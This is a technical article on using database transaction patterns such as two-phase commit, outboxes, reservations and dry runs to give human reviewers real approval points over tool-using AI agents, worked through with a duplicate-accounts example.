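# Database transaction patterns as approval points for AI agents that use tools

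## Agents, transactions and what makes an approval real

A tool-using agent is a language model that repeatedly calls software, reads the result and decides what to call next. Some calls only look things up, but others change a customer record, cancel a contract or send a message, often faster than a person can follow.

Database engineers took up a related problem in the early 1970s, when many programs shared the same records and any of them might fail halfway through a change. Their main answer was the transaction, a group of operations that either commits, which makes all its changes final, or aborts, which discards them all. The moment just before commit matters for supervising an agent because the changes are ready but not yet final. If a person can see the pending changes at that moment and refuse them, and the refusal prevents the commit, the system has an approval point.

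Suppose an operations agent at a subscription business has to close 40 duplicate customer accounts. For each one, it merges two rows in the company's database, cancels the spare subscription through an outside payment service, and emails the customer. That makes 120 changes, and only the 40 merges happen in a system the company runs. Some of the 40 may not be duplicates, because a father and son with the same name and address can look like one customer who signed up twice.

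### From a request to an effect

The model in such an agent never accesses the database directly. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the usual loop. The application sends the model the user's instructions and a list of tools, with the arguments each one takes. The model replies with a structured request, such as a call to the tool that cancels a subscription, with account number 8813 as the argument. The application's code runs the operation and sends back the result, and the model then makes another request or finishes.

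The application could therefore have a person approve a request before it takes effect, but by default it does not. Anthropic's *Tool Runner (SDK)*, a ready-made version of the loop, runs each tool as soon as the model calls it, and Anthropic recommends that developers write the loop by hand where a human must approve. Tools that run on Anthropic's own servers, such as web search and code execution, leave little opportunity for approval because the work is normally complete before the application learns of the request.

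The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, also makes tools "model-controlled" by default, meaning the model can find and invoke them on its own. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it doesn't require any particular way of asking. The July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026) made asking easier by letting a server respond to a call with a request for input. The client then repeats the original call with the person's answer attached. Supabase, a database host, wants to use this to have people confirm queries that would delete data.

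Without such a stop, a call has usually taken effect by the time it returns. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the software that runs the loop, which commonly treats a tool's effect as settled once the tool returns. The payment service carries out each of the 40 cancellation requests as it arrives, and nothing in a request marks it as part of a larger job. If someone spots the father and son at account 23, the first 22 cancellations have already happened, and restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point doesn't reverse them.

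### Transactions, logs and keys

Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, took the idea of a transaction from contract law, where parties can negotiate for as long as they like and nothing binds them until they sign. *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery* (Haerder and Reuter, 1983) set out the four properties that engineers still abbreviate as ACID. Merging two customer rows illustrates each property.

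- Atomicity: all of the transaction happens or none of it does. The order history moves to the surviving row and the spare row disappears, or both rows stay as they were.
- Consistency: a transaction that commits leaves the data within the database's rules, for instance that every order belongs to an existing customer.
- Isolation: other programs running at the same time cannot see the merge half done.
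- Durability: once the merge has committed, it survives any later crash.

Consistency means only that a transaction satisfies the database's rules, so a merge of a father's and son's records can be consistent and still be wrong. Durability then preserves the mistake just as it would a correct change. After commit, Haerder and Reuter write, only a "countertransaction" can remove the effects of a faulty transaction. Gray called this a compensating transaction and gave the example of an underpaid worker who gets a second payment for the difference. In both accounts, the system can't discard a change after commit, so a person's veto has to come before it.

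Databases provide these guarantees largely through write-ahead logging. As PostgreSQL's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* explains, the system must record a change in a log before it alters the data files. In Gray's scheme, each log record holds the old and new values, so the system can undo an unfinished transaction or repeat a finished one after a crash. He compared the log to the string Theseus followed out of the labyrinth. The string did not revive the Minotaur, and the log likewise cannot reverse effects outside the database.

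Gray classed such effects separately as "real" actions. His examples were cash dispensers and the moving parts of aeroplane wings. A system cannot undo a real action, so it must log the operation and wait for the commit before performing it. An outbox applies the same principle by storing outgoing emails or requests in a queue until their transaction commits.

If an agent's request to an outside service times out, the agent cannot tell whether the service acted. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes the usual remedy. The client attaches a unique identifier, the idempotency key, which the server uses to recognise a repeat and avoid doing the work twice. In the first version of its programming interface, the payment company Stripe stores its reply to the first request, returns the same reply to any retry with that key,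 and reports an error if the retry's parameters differ (*Idempotent requests*). Stripe may delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and it then treats a reused key as a new request. If a refund times out on Friday and the agent waits until Monday for a person's answer before retrying, the customer may get the money twice.

### A program that nobody has written yet

All of this machinery assumes a short program that is written before it runs. Haerder and Reuter's standard case is a transfer between two bank accounts, and they expect transactions to take between 10 milliseconds and a second. Gray already saw problems with longer transactions. A travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel completes a separate transaction with each company and cannot abort any of them unilaterally, and the whole trip may stay open for weeks. A language-model agent's steps are not even written in advance,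 because it chooses each one after seeing the last result. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) notes that such workflows take shape as they run and that agents often discover which resources they need only along the way. Our operations agent may find an open billing dispute when it reads account 17, and a reviewer could not have read its next step in a plan beforehand. A person who approves at the start therefore approves an intention. To approve the actual steps, they have to wait until the end, and the system has to hold back every effect until then, including those whose results the agent needs in order to continue.

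### Which effects can wait, and which can come back

How much a system can hold back or undo depends on the effect. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines three classes formally. An action $a$ is reversible if some inverse $a^{-1}$ exists such that

$$\mathrm{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \mathrm{exec}(a) \equiv \mathrm{id},$$

that is, doing the action and then its inverse amounts to doing nothing. It is compensable if no exact inverse exists but some other action brings the world to an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive. Mohammadi and colleagues also ask about timing: does the tool act the moment the agent calls it, or can the system defer it? Together the two questions give four classes.

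| Class | In the duplicate-accounts job | What a refusal can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Can be held | A merge inside an open transaction; an email in the outbox | The system discards it, and nothing has happened |
| Can be reversed | A committed merge, if the company saved the old rows and nobody has used or changed the merged one | The old rows come back |
| Can be compensated, with residue | A cancelled subscription | The customer gets a new subscription, but perhaps at a higher price, and has already had a cancellation notice |
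| Cannot be taken back | An email that the customer has read | A second email that explains the first |

The classes describe an effect at a given moment, so one operation can pass through several. For example, an email can be stopped while it is in the outbox but not after it is sent. Even the cancellation can wait in a queue if the agent can continue without the payment service's reply. *Atomix* gives the agent a placeholder acknowledgement for some held calls. This is enough for a confirmation email, but not for a call whose real reply would have shown that the customer is owed a refund.

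Undoing a change exactly takes more than a backup. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration in *Can You Undo It?*. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the change must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Our merge can fail the last condition within minutes, if the son logs in and sees his father's orders.

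They also sorted 536 real tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers into five levels by how hard their effects are to reverse. They put 333 in the lowest level, for calls that only read, and 115 of the other 203 in the highest, which covers content delivered to outsiders and other effects that nobody can undo. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's help, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 higher, so the exact shares deserve little weight. Still, the sample does not support the idea that a rollback can fix most of the mistakes agents make.

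### Five tests for an approval

A confirmation box is easy to add to an agent's loop, but whether it lets anyone make a real decision depends on what the rest of the system does. Five tests cover most of what the system needs to do.

1. *Nothing that matters happens before the decision.* If the agent cancels the subscriptions and then asks whether to go ahead, the person is reviewing history. *Cordon* (2026), a design for task-level agent transactions, meets this test for outside effects by staging them until the whole task has passed validation. *Atomix* meets it only in part. It holds emails, but it makes reservations at once and cancels them if the transaction aborts, so the hotel sees a booking that nobody has yet approved.

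2. *The reviewer sees the true effects.* A prompt that reads "merge 8812 and 8813" shows the call. It does not show that the spare row's store credit will vanish. Tool descriptions are a weak substitute. A March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains the standard's four hints, which state whether a tool only reads, whether it destroys data, whether repeating it is safe and whether it reaches outside systems. Clients must distrust these hints unless they trust the server, since a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints with their own labels for 481 tools and found 118 differences. In 20 cases the hints would have let a tool run without the approval that the labels called for.

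3. *What runs is what the reviewer approved.* With the protocol's new confirmation step, the call that prompts the question and the call that finally runs are separate messages, so some component has to check that they match. Payment services already do something similar when they reject an old idempotency key that arrives with new parameters. Matching text is not sufficient, though. If the customer upgraded the "spare" account over lunch, the same cancellation now does more harm, and the person has given a stale approval, one for a state of affairs that no longer exists.

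4. *A refusal leaves the world clean.* For held effects this costs almost nothing. For the rest, the fees, notices and lost prices that survive an undo are residue, and the reviewer should know about them before choosing. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical software, has its rollback window mark the effects that it cannot compensate, to avoid a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility". A button labelled "undo all" that restored 40 rows and left 40 subscriptions cancelled would create that illusion.

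5. *The reviewer really decides.* The person needs enough time and knowledge to say no, and the no has to bind the agent. If the agent also has a command line and the database password, refusing one merge request only closes one route. The surrounding habits count too. According to the Model Context Protocol post, developers of autonomous agents tend to treat confirmations as friction and to rely on sandboxes, which confine what the agent can reach.

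These demands compete. Holding all 120 changes until the reviewer decides means a refusal leaves nothing to undo, but the accounts keep changing while the reviewer is away, and someone who faces 120 items late in the day may approve them all without reading. Database engineering offers four patterns that balance these demands differently. Two-phase commit and private branches delay the effects until the decision. A dry run predicts the effects before they happen. A saga lets each step take effect immediately and, if the reviewer refuses, runs further steps to compensate.

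## Two-phase commit with a person's vote

A single database can hold a change open until someone approves it. When a change spans several systems, one may commit while another fails, leaving only part of the approved change in place. Two-phase commit, a protocol from the 1970s, prevents this between systems that support it. Suppose the warehouse in the duplicate-accounts job keeps its own database of parcels, so each merge must happen in both databases or in neither.

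### The protocol step by step

*Distributed Recovery*, a chapter of the textbook by Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, describes the two-phase commit protocol for one coordinating program and any number of participants. Here, the participants are the two databases.

1. The coordinator notes in its log that the protocol has begun and sends each participant a vote request.
2. A participant that can make the change saves it to storage that survives a crash, writes "yes" in its own log and only then sends its Yes. It is now in the prepared state. A participant that cannot make the change votes No and aborts at once.
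3. If every vote is Yes, the coordinator writes a commit record in its log. If a vote is No or missing, it writes an abort record.
4. The coordinator sends out the decision, and each prepared participant records it and carries it out.

A transaction is committed once the coordinator writes the commit record to its log. The coordinator notifies the participants only afterward, which makes recovery possible. If it restarts and finds a record that the transaction began but no decision, it can safely abort because it cannot have sent a commit message. A participant that finds no "yes" vote in its log can also abort. But a participant that finds its "yes" vote and no outcome must request the outcome from another process, since the others may have committed or aborted while it was down.

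The textbook also states what any such protocol must guarantee. All participants that reach a decision reach the same one, nobody can reverse a decision, and a commit requires a Yes from everyone, so any voter can veto it. Unanimous Yes votes guarantee a commit only if nothing fails along the way.

*Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) counts $3N-1$ messages for two-phase commit with $N$ participants in the normal case, which is five for our two databases. Sending them takes far less time than a person needs to read a screen.

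### Two places for the reviewer

Gray compared the protocol to a wedding. The minister asks each party for consent, and neither can back out alone after saying "I do". The minister then pronounces them married. A reviewer can act as either one of the parties or the minister.

When the reviewer is a party to the commit, they vote alongside the databases. A No from the reviewer stops the merge, but after a Yes the warehouse database may still vote No, perhaps because a conflicting update has just forced it to abort. The coordinator can collect the reviewer's vote before asking the databases to prepare, so that they don't have to stay prepared while the reviewer decides. The drawback is that the accounts may change between the reviewer's Yes and the databases' votes, which makes the approval stale.

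The reviewer answers last, after both databases have saved the exact changes they would commit and locked the affected rows so that no other program can alter them. A Yes takes effect even if a database crashes a second later, because the prepared change survives the crash. A No makes both databases discard the changes. The drawback is that the rows stay locked in both databases while the reviewer decides.

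The minister's role still requires a program. Lindsay explains in *Jim Gray at IBM* that the step to "committed" has to be a single write to permanent storage. A reviewer's click is not such a write. If the machine fails between the click and the commit record, the transaction has not committed, and the restarted coordinator may abort it. The program should therefore treat the reviewer's answer as the last missing vote, write the decision itself, and then show the reviewer the outcome from the log, because a screen that shows "approved" as soon as someone clicks may report a merge that never happened.

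### When the reviewer doesn't answer

If the reviewer goes home without deciding, both databases stay prepared, and neither can release its locks on its own. *Nonblocking Commit Protocols* (Skeen, 1981) works through the equivalent case with machines. In a transaction with three sites, the third votes Yes, and then the coordinator and the second site both crash. One of them may have aborted the transaction, or the coordinator may have ordered a commit that the second site carried out just before it failed. The third site can't determine which happened, so it has to wait with its locks in place, which database engineers call blocking.

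Skeen found the exact conditions for avoiding it. For each state that a site can be in, list the states that the other sites might be in at the same moment. A protocol never blocks when sites crash if and only if

- no state has both "committed" and "aborted" on its list, and
- no state in which a site is still unsure that everyone voted Yes has "committed" on its list.

The prepared state of two-phase commit fails both conditions. Skeen adds a buffer state between "prepared" and "committed", in which every site learns that the vote was unanimous before any site commits. The sites that survive a crash can then work out a safe decision among themselves. But his proof assumes that the network never fails and that it reliably reports crashed sites. *Distributed Recovery* points out that every protocol of this kind may block if messages can fail to get through.

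Gray and Lamport's Paxos Commit replaces the single coordinator with a group of $2F+1$ coordinators and makes progress as long as $F+1$ of them work, so a group of three can lose one. Two-phase commit is the special case $F=0$. The extra coordinators only agree on a decision and store it. They are not a panel of reviewers and don't assess whether the father and the son are the same customer. A company can use Paxos Commit to keep the reviewer's answer safe when one machine fails, but no protocol can supply the answer if the reviewer hasn't given one.

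A stand-in reviewer can take over when the first reviewer is away. Gray and Lamport describe a flaw in earlier commit designs, including the one in the Bernstein textbook, that applies here. These designs appoint a new coordinator when the first one fails, but don't explain what a participant should do if two processes both claim to be the coordinator. A reviewer who returns after the stand-in has taken over creates the same conflict. A single decision log that accepts only the first answer resolves it.

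The other way out is a deadline, and it matters a great deal which component enforces it.

| Who is waiting | For what | Can it abort alone when time runs out? |
|---|---|---|
| A database that has not voted | The vote request | Yes |
| The coordinator | The missing votes, including the reviewer's | Yes, until it writes the commit record |
| A prepared database | The decision | No |

Suppose an engineer configures the customer database to drop any prepared change after 30 minutes. The reviewer approves after 29 minutes and 59 seconds, the coordinator logs the commit, and the warehouse database commits its change. The customer database drops its change before the commit message arrives, so the parcels now belong to an account that was never merged. This can't happen if the coordinator enforces the deadline instead, because it can check that it hasn't logged a commit before it aborts.

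When the coordinator aborts at the deadline, silence counts as a refusal. *Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System* (Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck) describes a variant called presumed abort, in which a coordinator that has no record of a transaction treats it as aborted. The variant was meant to save messages and log writes, but it also suits approvals because a lost record can never count as a Yes. Committing automatically at the deadline would free the rows just as quickly, but it would treat a reviewer's absence as approval of every request.

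A deadline is harder to set for a person than for a machine. *Distributed Recovery* sets it at the longest time that a message, its processing and the reply can take, but nobody knows that maximum for a person. If the deadline is too short, the system refuses work that someone is still reading. If it is too long, the rows stay locked. An abort can also do harm when the request is urgent, such as blocking a stolen card, though it matters less for work that can wait until tomorrow, such as fixing duplicate accounts.

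### Services that cannot prepare

The protocol covers the 40 merges but not the other 80 changes, which are the cancellations at the payment service and the emails. To join the protocol, the payment service would have to store each cancellation, guarantee that it could still carry out the cancellation after a crash, prevent the customer from making conflicting changes in the meantime, and wait for an order from another company's coordinator. Any client could then freeze the service's records by never sending that order, which is a good reason for the service not to offer this.

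Most web services don't support the vote request that two-phase commit relies on. *A Survey of RESTful Transaction Models*, by Mihindukulasooriya, García-Castro and colleagues, counts the lack of a standard transaction mechanism among the main drawbacks of RESTful services, the common kind that programs call with ordinary web requests. A mail server doesn't support voting either, because it accepts a message and passes it on without waiting for a commit decision. A developer can write a wrapper that votes Yes on a payment service's behalf, but a Yes vote is a promise to commit or cancel as instructed, and the wrapper can't keep it if the service later refuses to cancel the payment.

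Two substitutes for two-phase commit require less from the outside service. The outbox pattern holds a request until the transaction commits. Try-confirm-cancel sends a request immediately, but that request only makes a reservation.

### The outbox

The outbox is based on Gray's rule that a real action must wait for the commit. Lindsay's example of a real action is firing a missile, for which the compensation might be "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". Gray distinguished real actions from unprotected actions, such as writing to a scratch file, which need no undoing, and from protected actions, such as database updates, which can be undone and must be if the transaction aborts. He counted the commit itself as a real action.

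Each real action waiting in Gray's log has a number, so the system can discard duplicates if a crash forces it to work through the log again.

A modern outbox works the same way. When the agent asks to email a customer, its tool adds the finished message to a table in the customer database, inside the same transaction as the merge. If the reviewer refuses, the database discards both the merge and the message. If the reviewer approves, it commits both, and a separate program then sends the messages in the table. The reviewer can also read the exact text that will go out, which is better than reading the agent's description of it.

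The outside service must accept a request some time after the agent made it, and it must recognise repeated requests. If the sending program crashes after handing over an email but before recording it as sent, it will send the email again when it restarts. The customer will then get two copies unless the request includes an idempotency key that the mail service honours.

The outbox doesn't require any advance guarantee from the service, which is also its weakness. The payment service may reject a queued cancellation after the merge is final because the spare account has an unpaid invoice. An outbox therefore ensures that no effect is sent before approval, but it can't ensure that every approved effect succeeds. Holding effects until approval is what matters to a reviewer who wants a veto. However, the outbox doesn't help an agent that needs the service's answer to plan its next step, because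 the answer comes only after the transaction has ended.

### Output that the system must be able to stand by

Researchers who study rollback recovery, which restarts crashed programs from saved states, also had to deal with real actions. A printer can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover the money it has paid out. Before the system sends output, it therefore has to make sure that it can recover the state that produced that output, whatever fails later. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues call this the output commit problem in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*.

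Restarting after a crash is a bigger problem for agents than for most programs, because a language model may give a different answer the second time. Suppose our agent decides that accounts 8812 and 8813 are duplicates and emails the customer, but the machine crashes before saving the model's reply. The restarted agent looks again, notices that their dates of birth differ and leaves the accounts alone, so the customer has an email about a merge that the company has no record of.

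One remedy in the survey is pessimistic logging. The system records every event that might turn out differently on a second run, before anyone outside can see the consequences. It also saves each input before the program uses it, since the outside world may not be able to repeat it. For an agent, the events to record are the model's replies, the tools' results and the reviewer's answer. If the system sends the first email before storing the approval, a crash can leave no record that anyone approved the delivered message.

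Elnozahy and colleagues measure the overhead in two ways: how long the system holds output before releasing it, and how much the program slows down. Writing to a log adds little to the delay, while a person's approval can add hours. Logging protects against crashes, but it doesn't prevent a system from perfectly recovering a mistaken decision, which approval is meant to catch.

### Reserve, then confirm or release

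Try-confirm-cancel suits an agent that needs a real answer before it can continue. The service first makes a reservation and returns an identifier for it. The client later confirms or cancels the reservation, which lapses after a time limit if the client does neither. Pardon and Pautasso show in *Atomic Distributed Transactions* that this needs no extension to HTTP, though they assume that the services follow the pattern.

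Under that assumption, the outside company has to do most of the work. Our payment service would need a state such as "cancellation pending", in which the subscription keeps running until a confirmation ends it. If the service offers only "cancel now", client code can't add that state.

A reservation has a time limit, whereas a prepared database waits indefinitely for a decision. Because the reservation expires if the client goes silent, the service never blocks, but the guarantee that everything happens or nothing does is lost. In Gray's travel agent example, suppose the hotel holds a room for 30 minutes and the airline holds a seat for 10. A reviewer who approves after 12 minutes gets the room without the flight. The reviewer's deadline therefore has to fall before the earliest limit, leaving a few minutes to send the confirmations and resend any that go missing.

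A reservation is also a small effect in its own right. While the reviewer thinks, nobody else can book that room.

### Why several irreversible effects cannot leave together

Neither substitute can release two irreversible effects as a unit when the services carry out requests immediately and don't guarantee beforehand that they will succeed. To see why, let $a$ be an irreversible effect at service $A$ and $b$ one at service $B$, and let a release program send the two requests.

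Suppose that both effects happen in a run, and that $a$ happens first. At that instant, $B$ has neither acted nor promised to act. So another run could be identical up to that instant, but $B$ then breaks down for good or rejects the request. The release program has the same information in both runs until $a$ has happened, so it carries out $a$ in both. In the second run, $b$ never happens and $a$ can't be undone. Only a program that never carries out both effects is safe from this outcome.

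Only $B$ can close the gap, by offering a prepared state or a reservation that it will honour. Checking beforehand that $B$ is ready isn't enough, because $B$ may fail a second later. If the program sends both requests at the same moment, the network may deliver one and lose the other. Repeating the request to $B$ helps with a short outage but not with a permanent refusal. Mohammadi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about ordinary web services and mail servers, so *Atomix* retries a limited number of times, stops, and records which effects went out and which failed.

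A transaction can include one effect of this kind if the program prepares everything else first, carries out that effect last, and then commits or aborts the rest according to the result. This is a reason to divide the duplicate-accounts job into 40 transactions, one per account, so that each has only one such effect. For each account, the two databases prepare the merge, the reviewer approves it, and the program then tells the payment service to cancel the spare subscription. If the cancellation succeeds, the program commits the merge, with the email waiting in the outbox. If the service rejects the request, the program aborts the merge and no email goes out. The email can safely come last because, if it fails to send, the program can send it again in the evening.

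The reviewer can still see all 40 accounts on one screen, but the screen should offer a separate decision for each. A single "approve all" button would make the reviewer think the batch succeeds or fails as a whole, when each account can succeed or fail separately.

### The request in doubt

This order of work depends on a clear answer from the payment service, and sometimes none arrives. After a timeout, the request is in doubt, meaning the sender can't tell what happened to it. The request may never have reached the service, or the service may have crashed before acting on it. The service may also have cancelled the subscription but failed to get its reply through, or it may still be working on the request.

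Better acknowledgements don't solve this. As *Distributed Recovery* explains, when a network receives no reply, the message may have failed to arrive, or the receiver may have got it and crashed before replying, and the network has no way to distinguish the two. A notice of non-delivery can also get lost, so it would need its own notice, and so on without end. Asking the service for the subscription's status only partly helps, because a delayed request may still arrive just after the service has replied "active".

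In two-phase commit, a prepared database can also be in doubt about a transaction's outcome, but only until the failures are repaired, because the protocol requires at least one machine to keep a record of the decision until every other participant confirms carrying it out. An outside service doesn't have to keep such a record for its clients. The closest equivalent is the reply that a service stores under an idempotency key, which Stripe may delete after a day. Within that time, the safest course is to repeat the request with the same key.

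After a timeout, an agent should tell the reviewer that the outcome is unknown. If it reports "the cancellation failed, shall I try again?", it is asking for a decision based on information that may be false. Retrying a cancellation does little harm, because cancelling a subscription twice has the same effect as cancelling it once, but retrying a refund under a new idempotency key can pay the customer twice. One approval should therefore cover one refund under one key, however many attempts it takes, and an attempt under a new key should go back to the reviewer as a new payment.

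## Dry runs and what a preview can show

Two-phase commit keeps the real changes ready and the rows locked while the reviewer decides. A dry run reports what an operation would change without making the changes, so it doesn't hold locks during the review and nobody else has to wait. But the reviewer sees a prediction, and the real run may turn out differently.

### Three ways to run without changing anything

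One way to produce a preview is to compute the difference between the current state and the desired one. Terraform, a tool made by HashiCorp, sets up servers and networks from a written description of the desired result. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the program reads the current state of the remote objects, compares it with the description and lists the actions that would make them match. Nothing changes until someone runs a second command, "apply". This method works well for anything whose state a program can read and compare, such as an active subscription that should be cancelled. It works poorly for sending an email, which is an event rather than a state.

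Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, offers a server-side dry run that processes a real request without storing the result. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the server fills in default values, validates the request and passes it through the usual admission controllers, which are plug-ins that can refuse or alter it. The server then returns the finished object, including any changes that the sender didn't ask for. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* recommends this preview for inspecting defaults. A dry run can show that the server would accept a request, but the program might still crash on starting, because Kubernetes starts programs only after it has stored the object that describes them.

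A program can preview a change by making it in a transaction, reading the resulting rows, and rolling back. When it previews the merge of accounts 8812 and 8813 this way, the database applies its own rules to the real data, so the preview can show that the spare row's store credit would vanish. The rows stay locked only briefly, until the rollback. Databases such as PostgreSQL can postpone some checks until commit, so a merge that would fail at commit looks fine in the preview unless the program forces those checks to run early.

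### Where the preview and the real run part

Some values don't exist until the change happens. In sample output from HashiCorp, Terraform prints "(known after apply)" where the name of a new resource will go. Marking unknown values this way is good practice for any preview because reviewers can see what is missing.

A dry run can also have side effects. Suppose the customer database has a trigger, a small program that runs whenever a row is deleted, that tells a marketing service to forget the customer. Rolling back restores the row, but the marketing service has already received the message. Kubernetes had the same problem with its admission controllers. Its design document, *KEP-576*, lists several built-in controllers that might have side effects, including the one that enforces resource quotas. Under this design, the server rejects a dry run if the request would pass through an outside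 plug-in that hasn't declared support for dry runs. Agent systems need the same rule and should refuse to preview a tool call unless the tool's developer has declared a safe dry-run mode.

Many services have no dry-run mode. Our payment service may offer a test environment, but it would hold invented customers rather than our own customers and their unpaid bills. The system can still check the form of a request. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested automatic checks on 9,930 shell commands, the typed instructions that many agents use to operate a computer. The checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Similar checks on our agent's calls would catch a nonexistent tool or an unsupported option, but they would miss a mistyped account number or a well-formed cancellation that the payment service is going to refuse.

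Finally, the system can change between the preview and the run. HashiCorp warns that other people's changes in the meantime may alter the final effect, and advises users to recheck the final plan before applying it. How much harm such changes do depends on how the plan identifies its targets. Althoubi also tested 640 edits to program code. When a file had shifted by a single line, edits placed by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files without raising an error, whereas edits that searched for the surrounding text failed cleanly. A plan for our accounts should therefore list the account numbers and the expected contents of each account. An instruction to merge "the twelfth pair on the list" could merge two different people's accounts if someone has added a row.

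### Letting a model imagine the answer

When a service can't preview a call, a language model can simulate the service. ToolEmu did this in 2023 for safety testing, using a model to generate the tools' replies so that researchers could look for risky behaviour without touching real systems. Plausible replies are enough for that purpose, but a reviewer needs to know how the real service will respond, such as what a payment service will return for a specific account that day.

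Models are poor at predicting what a tool call will change, even when they can see the tool's code and the complete state of the system. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models this information along with a tool call, and asked for the resulting reply and changes. The models got the state right at least 99% of the time when the call changed nothing, but when it changed something, they got the whole new state right in only 10% to 23% of cases. The scoring was strict and counted a prediction as wrong if it missed a clock time that nobody could have known. But some mistakes were plainer. When asked to simulate a valid call that recorded three wildlife sightings, four of six models rejected the call for reasons that appear nowhere in the code, such as an "invalid" latitude of 38.75.

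These errors often don't show in the replies. For four of the models, 50% to 64% of the wrong states involving three or more changes came with exactly the right message. A reviewer would read "accounts merged successfully", which is true, above a list of changes that leaves out the lost store credit.

Predicting failures correctly matters even more for an approval, because a reviewer most needs to know which calls will fail. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026), three open models predicted the results of actions in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The smallest model described 86% of impossible actions as if they had worked, and the two larger ones described 25% and 27% that way. Seeing the true results beforehand improved the models' choices by 8 to 11 percentage points, while their own predictions changed them by at most 1.2 points.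 Chen and Chen conclude that such a simulation mostly restates what the model already believes. These were fairly small models, but a larger model also couldn't account for an unpaid invoice it had never seen.

One false success can also invalidate every step after it. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent play ALFWorld against a simulator that was just a prompted language model. The agent completed 97% of its tasks, but when the researchers replayed the same actions in the real game, 3% succeeded. In one case, the agent tried to put down a tissue box with a command the game doesn't support. The simulator reported that the box was in place, and its later replies were all consistent with that error.

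Better simulators narrow the gap. Long and colleagues gave their simulator notes drawn from recorded sessions and a running account of the game's state. With these, 85% of the tasks succeeded on replay, close to the agent's 93% in the real game. In a second game, about science experiments, the same method raised the figure only from 45% to 60%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained simulators on tens of thousands of recorded sessions. These stayed accurate in closed text games but drifted on a simulated shopping site, where search results are hard to invent. One agent's rehearsed actions worked on the actual site only 56% as often as its ordinary attempts. When the rehearsal started from real search results, that figure rose to nearly 100%.

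The wording of an error can affect what an agent does next. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated and real versions of 14 tools from the office application Lark, using 50 recorded calls, half of which had failed. The baseline simulator produced generic error messages instead of the server's own codes. An agent that reads "cancellation failed" may try again, whereas one that reads "invoice 552 is unpaid" would deal with the invoice.

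### Why a preview of a whole task becomes a guess

Terraform can list every step in advance because a fixed program derives them all from two descriptions. An agent chooses each call after reading the previous answers:

$$a_{t+1} = \pi(o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_t, o_{t+1}),$$

where $a$ stands for a call, $o$ for what the agent has read, and $\pi$ for the model's way of choosing. Once one $o$ is simulated, every later $a$ is only what the agent would do *if* that answer were true. The preview may still be right, but nobody can tell from reading it.

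Suppose three of our 40 spare subscriptions have unpaid invoices, and the payment service won't cancel a subscription until the customer has paid. A simulator that doesn't account for the invoices returns "cancelled" every time. The preview shows all 120 changes succeeding, and the reviewer approves them.

In the real run, 37 accounts go as planned. On the other three, the agent gets a refusal that the preview didn't show, and it must choose what to do next. It might skip the account, pay the invoice from the customer's store credit, move the debt to the surviving account, or write it off. The reviewer has seen none of these options, and all but the first affect someone's money.

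That simulator was right about 37 of 40 calls, or 92.5%. If each cancellation independently had a 92.5% chance of success, a preview showing 40 successes would be entirely correct only about 4% of the time, since $0.925^{40} \approx 0.04$. The accounts hardly depend on each other, so a wrong answer about account 17 doesn't invalidate the preview of account 18. In Gray's example of a trip, a wrong answer about the flight also invalidates the previews of the hotel and the car.

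A partial remedy is to simulate only the calls that change something. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Gecko*, 2026) built a simulator in which an agent rehearses its calls before making them. They warn that it is less suitable for tools that depend on hidden databases, such as airline reservations. In a test with such databases, they let the agent's read-only calls go to the real data and simulated only the writes. In our job, the agent could look up all 40 subscriptions first, and the preview would then show the three invoices. This works only if the service offers the lookup and someone knows that unpaid invoices block a cancellation.

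Combining simulated writes with real reads can mislead the agent. After a simulated cancellation, a real lookup still returns "active", so the agent may conclude that its call failed and repeat it. To prevent this, the simulator has to record its simulated changes and apply them to the results of real lookups, or the agent needs a private copy of the data that it can change.

Rehearsal can improve an agent's performance. Gecko raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a standard test of tool calls from 75.6% to 81.1%. When Li and colleagues had agents simulate the irreversible checkout step on the shopping site before taking it, all seven agents bought the right thing more often. These results support letting an agent rehearse in private, but they don't make the rehearsal good evidence for a reviewer. A reviewer would do better with a preview that stops at the first answer nobody can know in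 advance and marks the rest as a guess.

### Plans that bind the run

A preview alone doesn't commit anyone to the changes it shows. HashiCorp calls an unsaved Terraform plan "speculative", and running "apply" without a saved plan creates a new one and asks the user to approve it. If the user saves the plan to a file and applies that file, Terraform makes only the changes listed in it, even if the plan and apply steps run on different machines at different times, according to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*.

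For an agent, this takes the model out of the final run. The agent investigates the accounts and writes the list, the reviewer approves it, and an ordinary program carries it out. If the payment service refuses a cancellation, the program stops work on that account and reports back, because it can't devise an alternative such as writing off the invoice. Anything new the agent proposes goes to the reviewer as a new plan. Gecko instead adds the successful rehearsal to the agent's instructions as guidance, and the agent then does the task afresh with real tools, so a reviewer who approved the rehearsal would be approving guidance rather than the actions the agent goes on to take.

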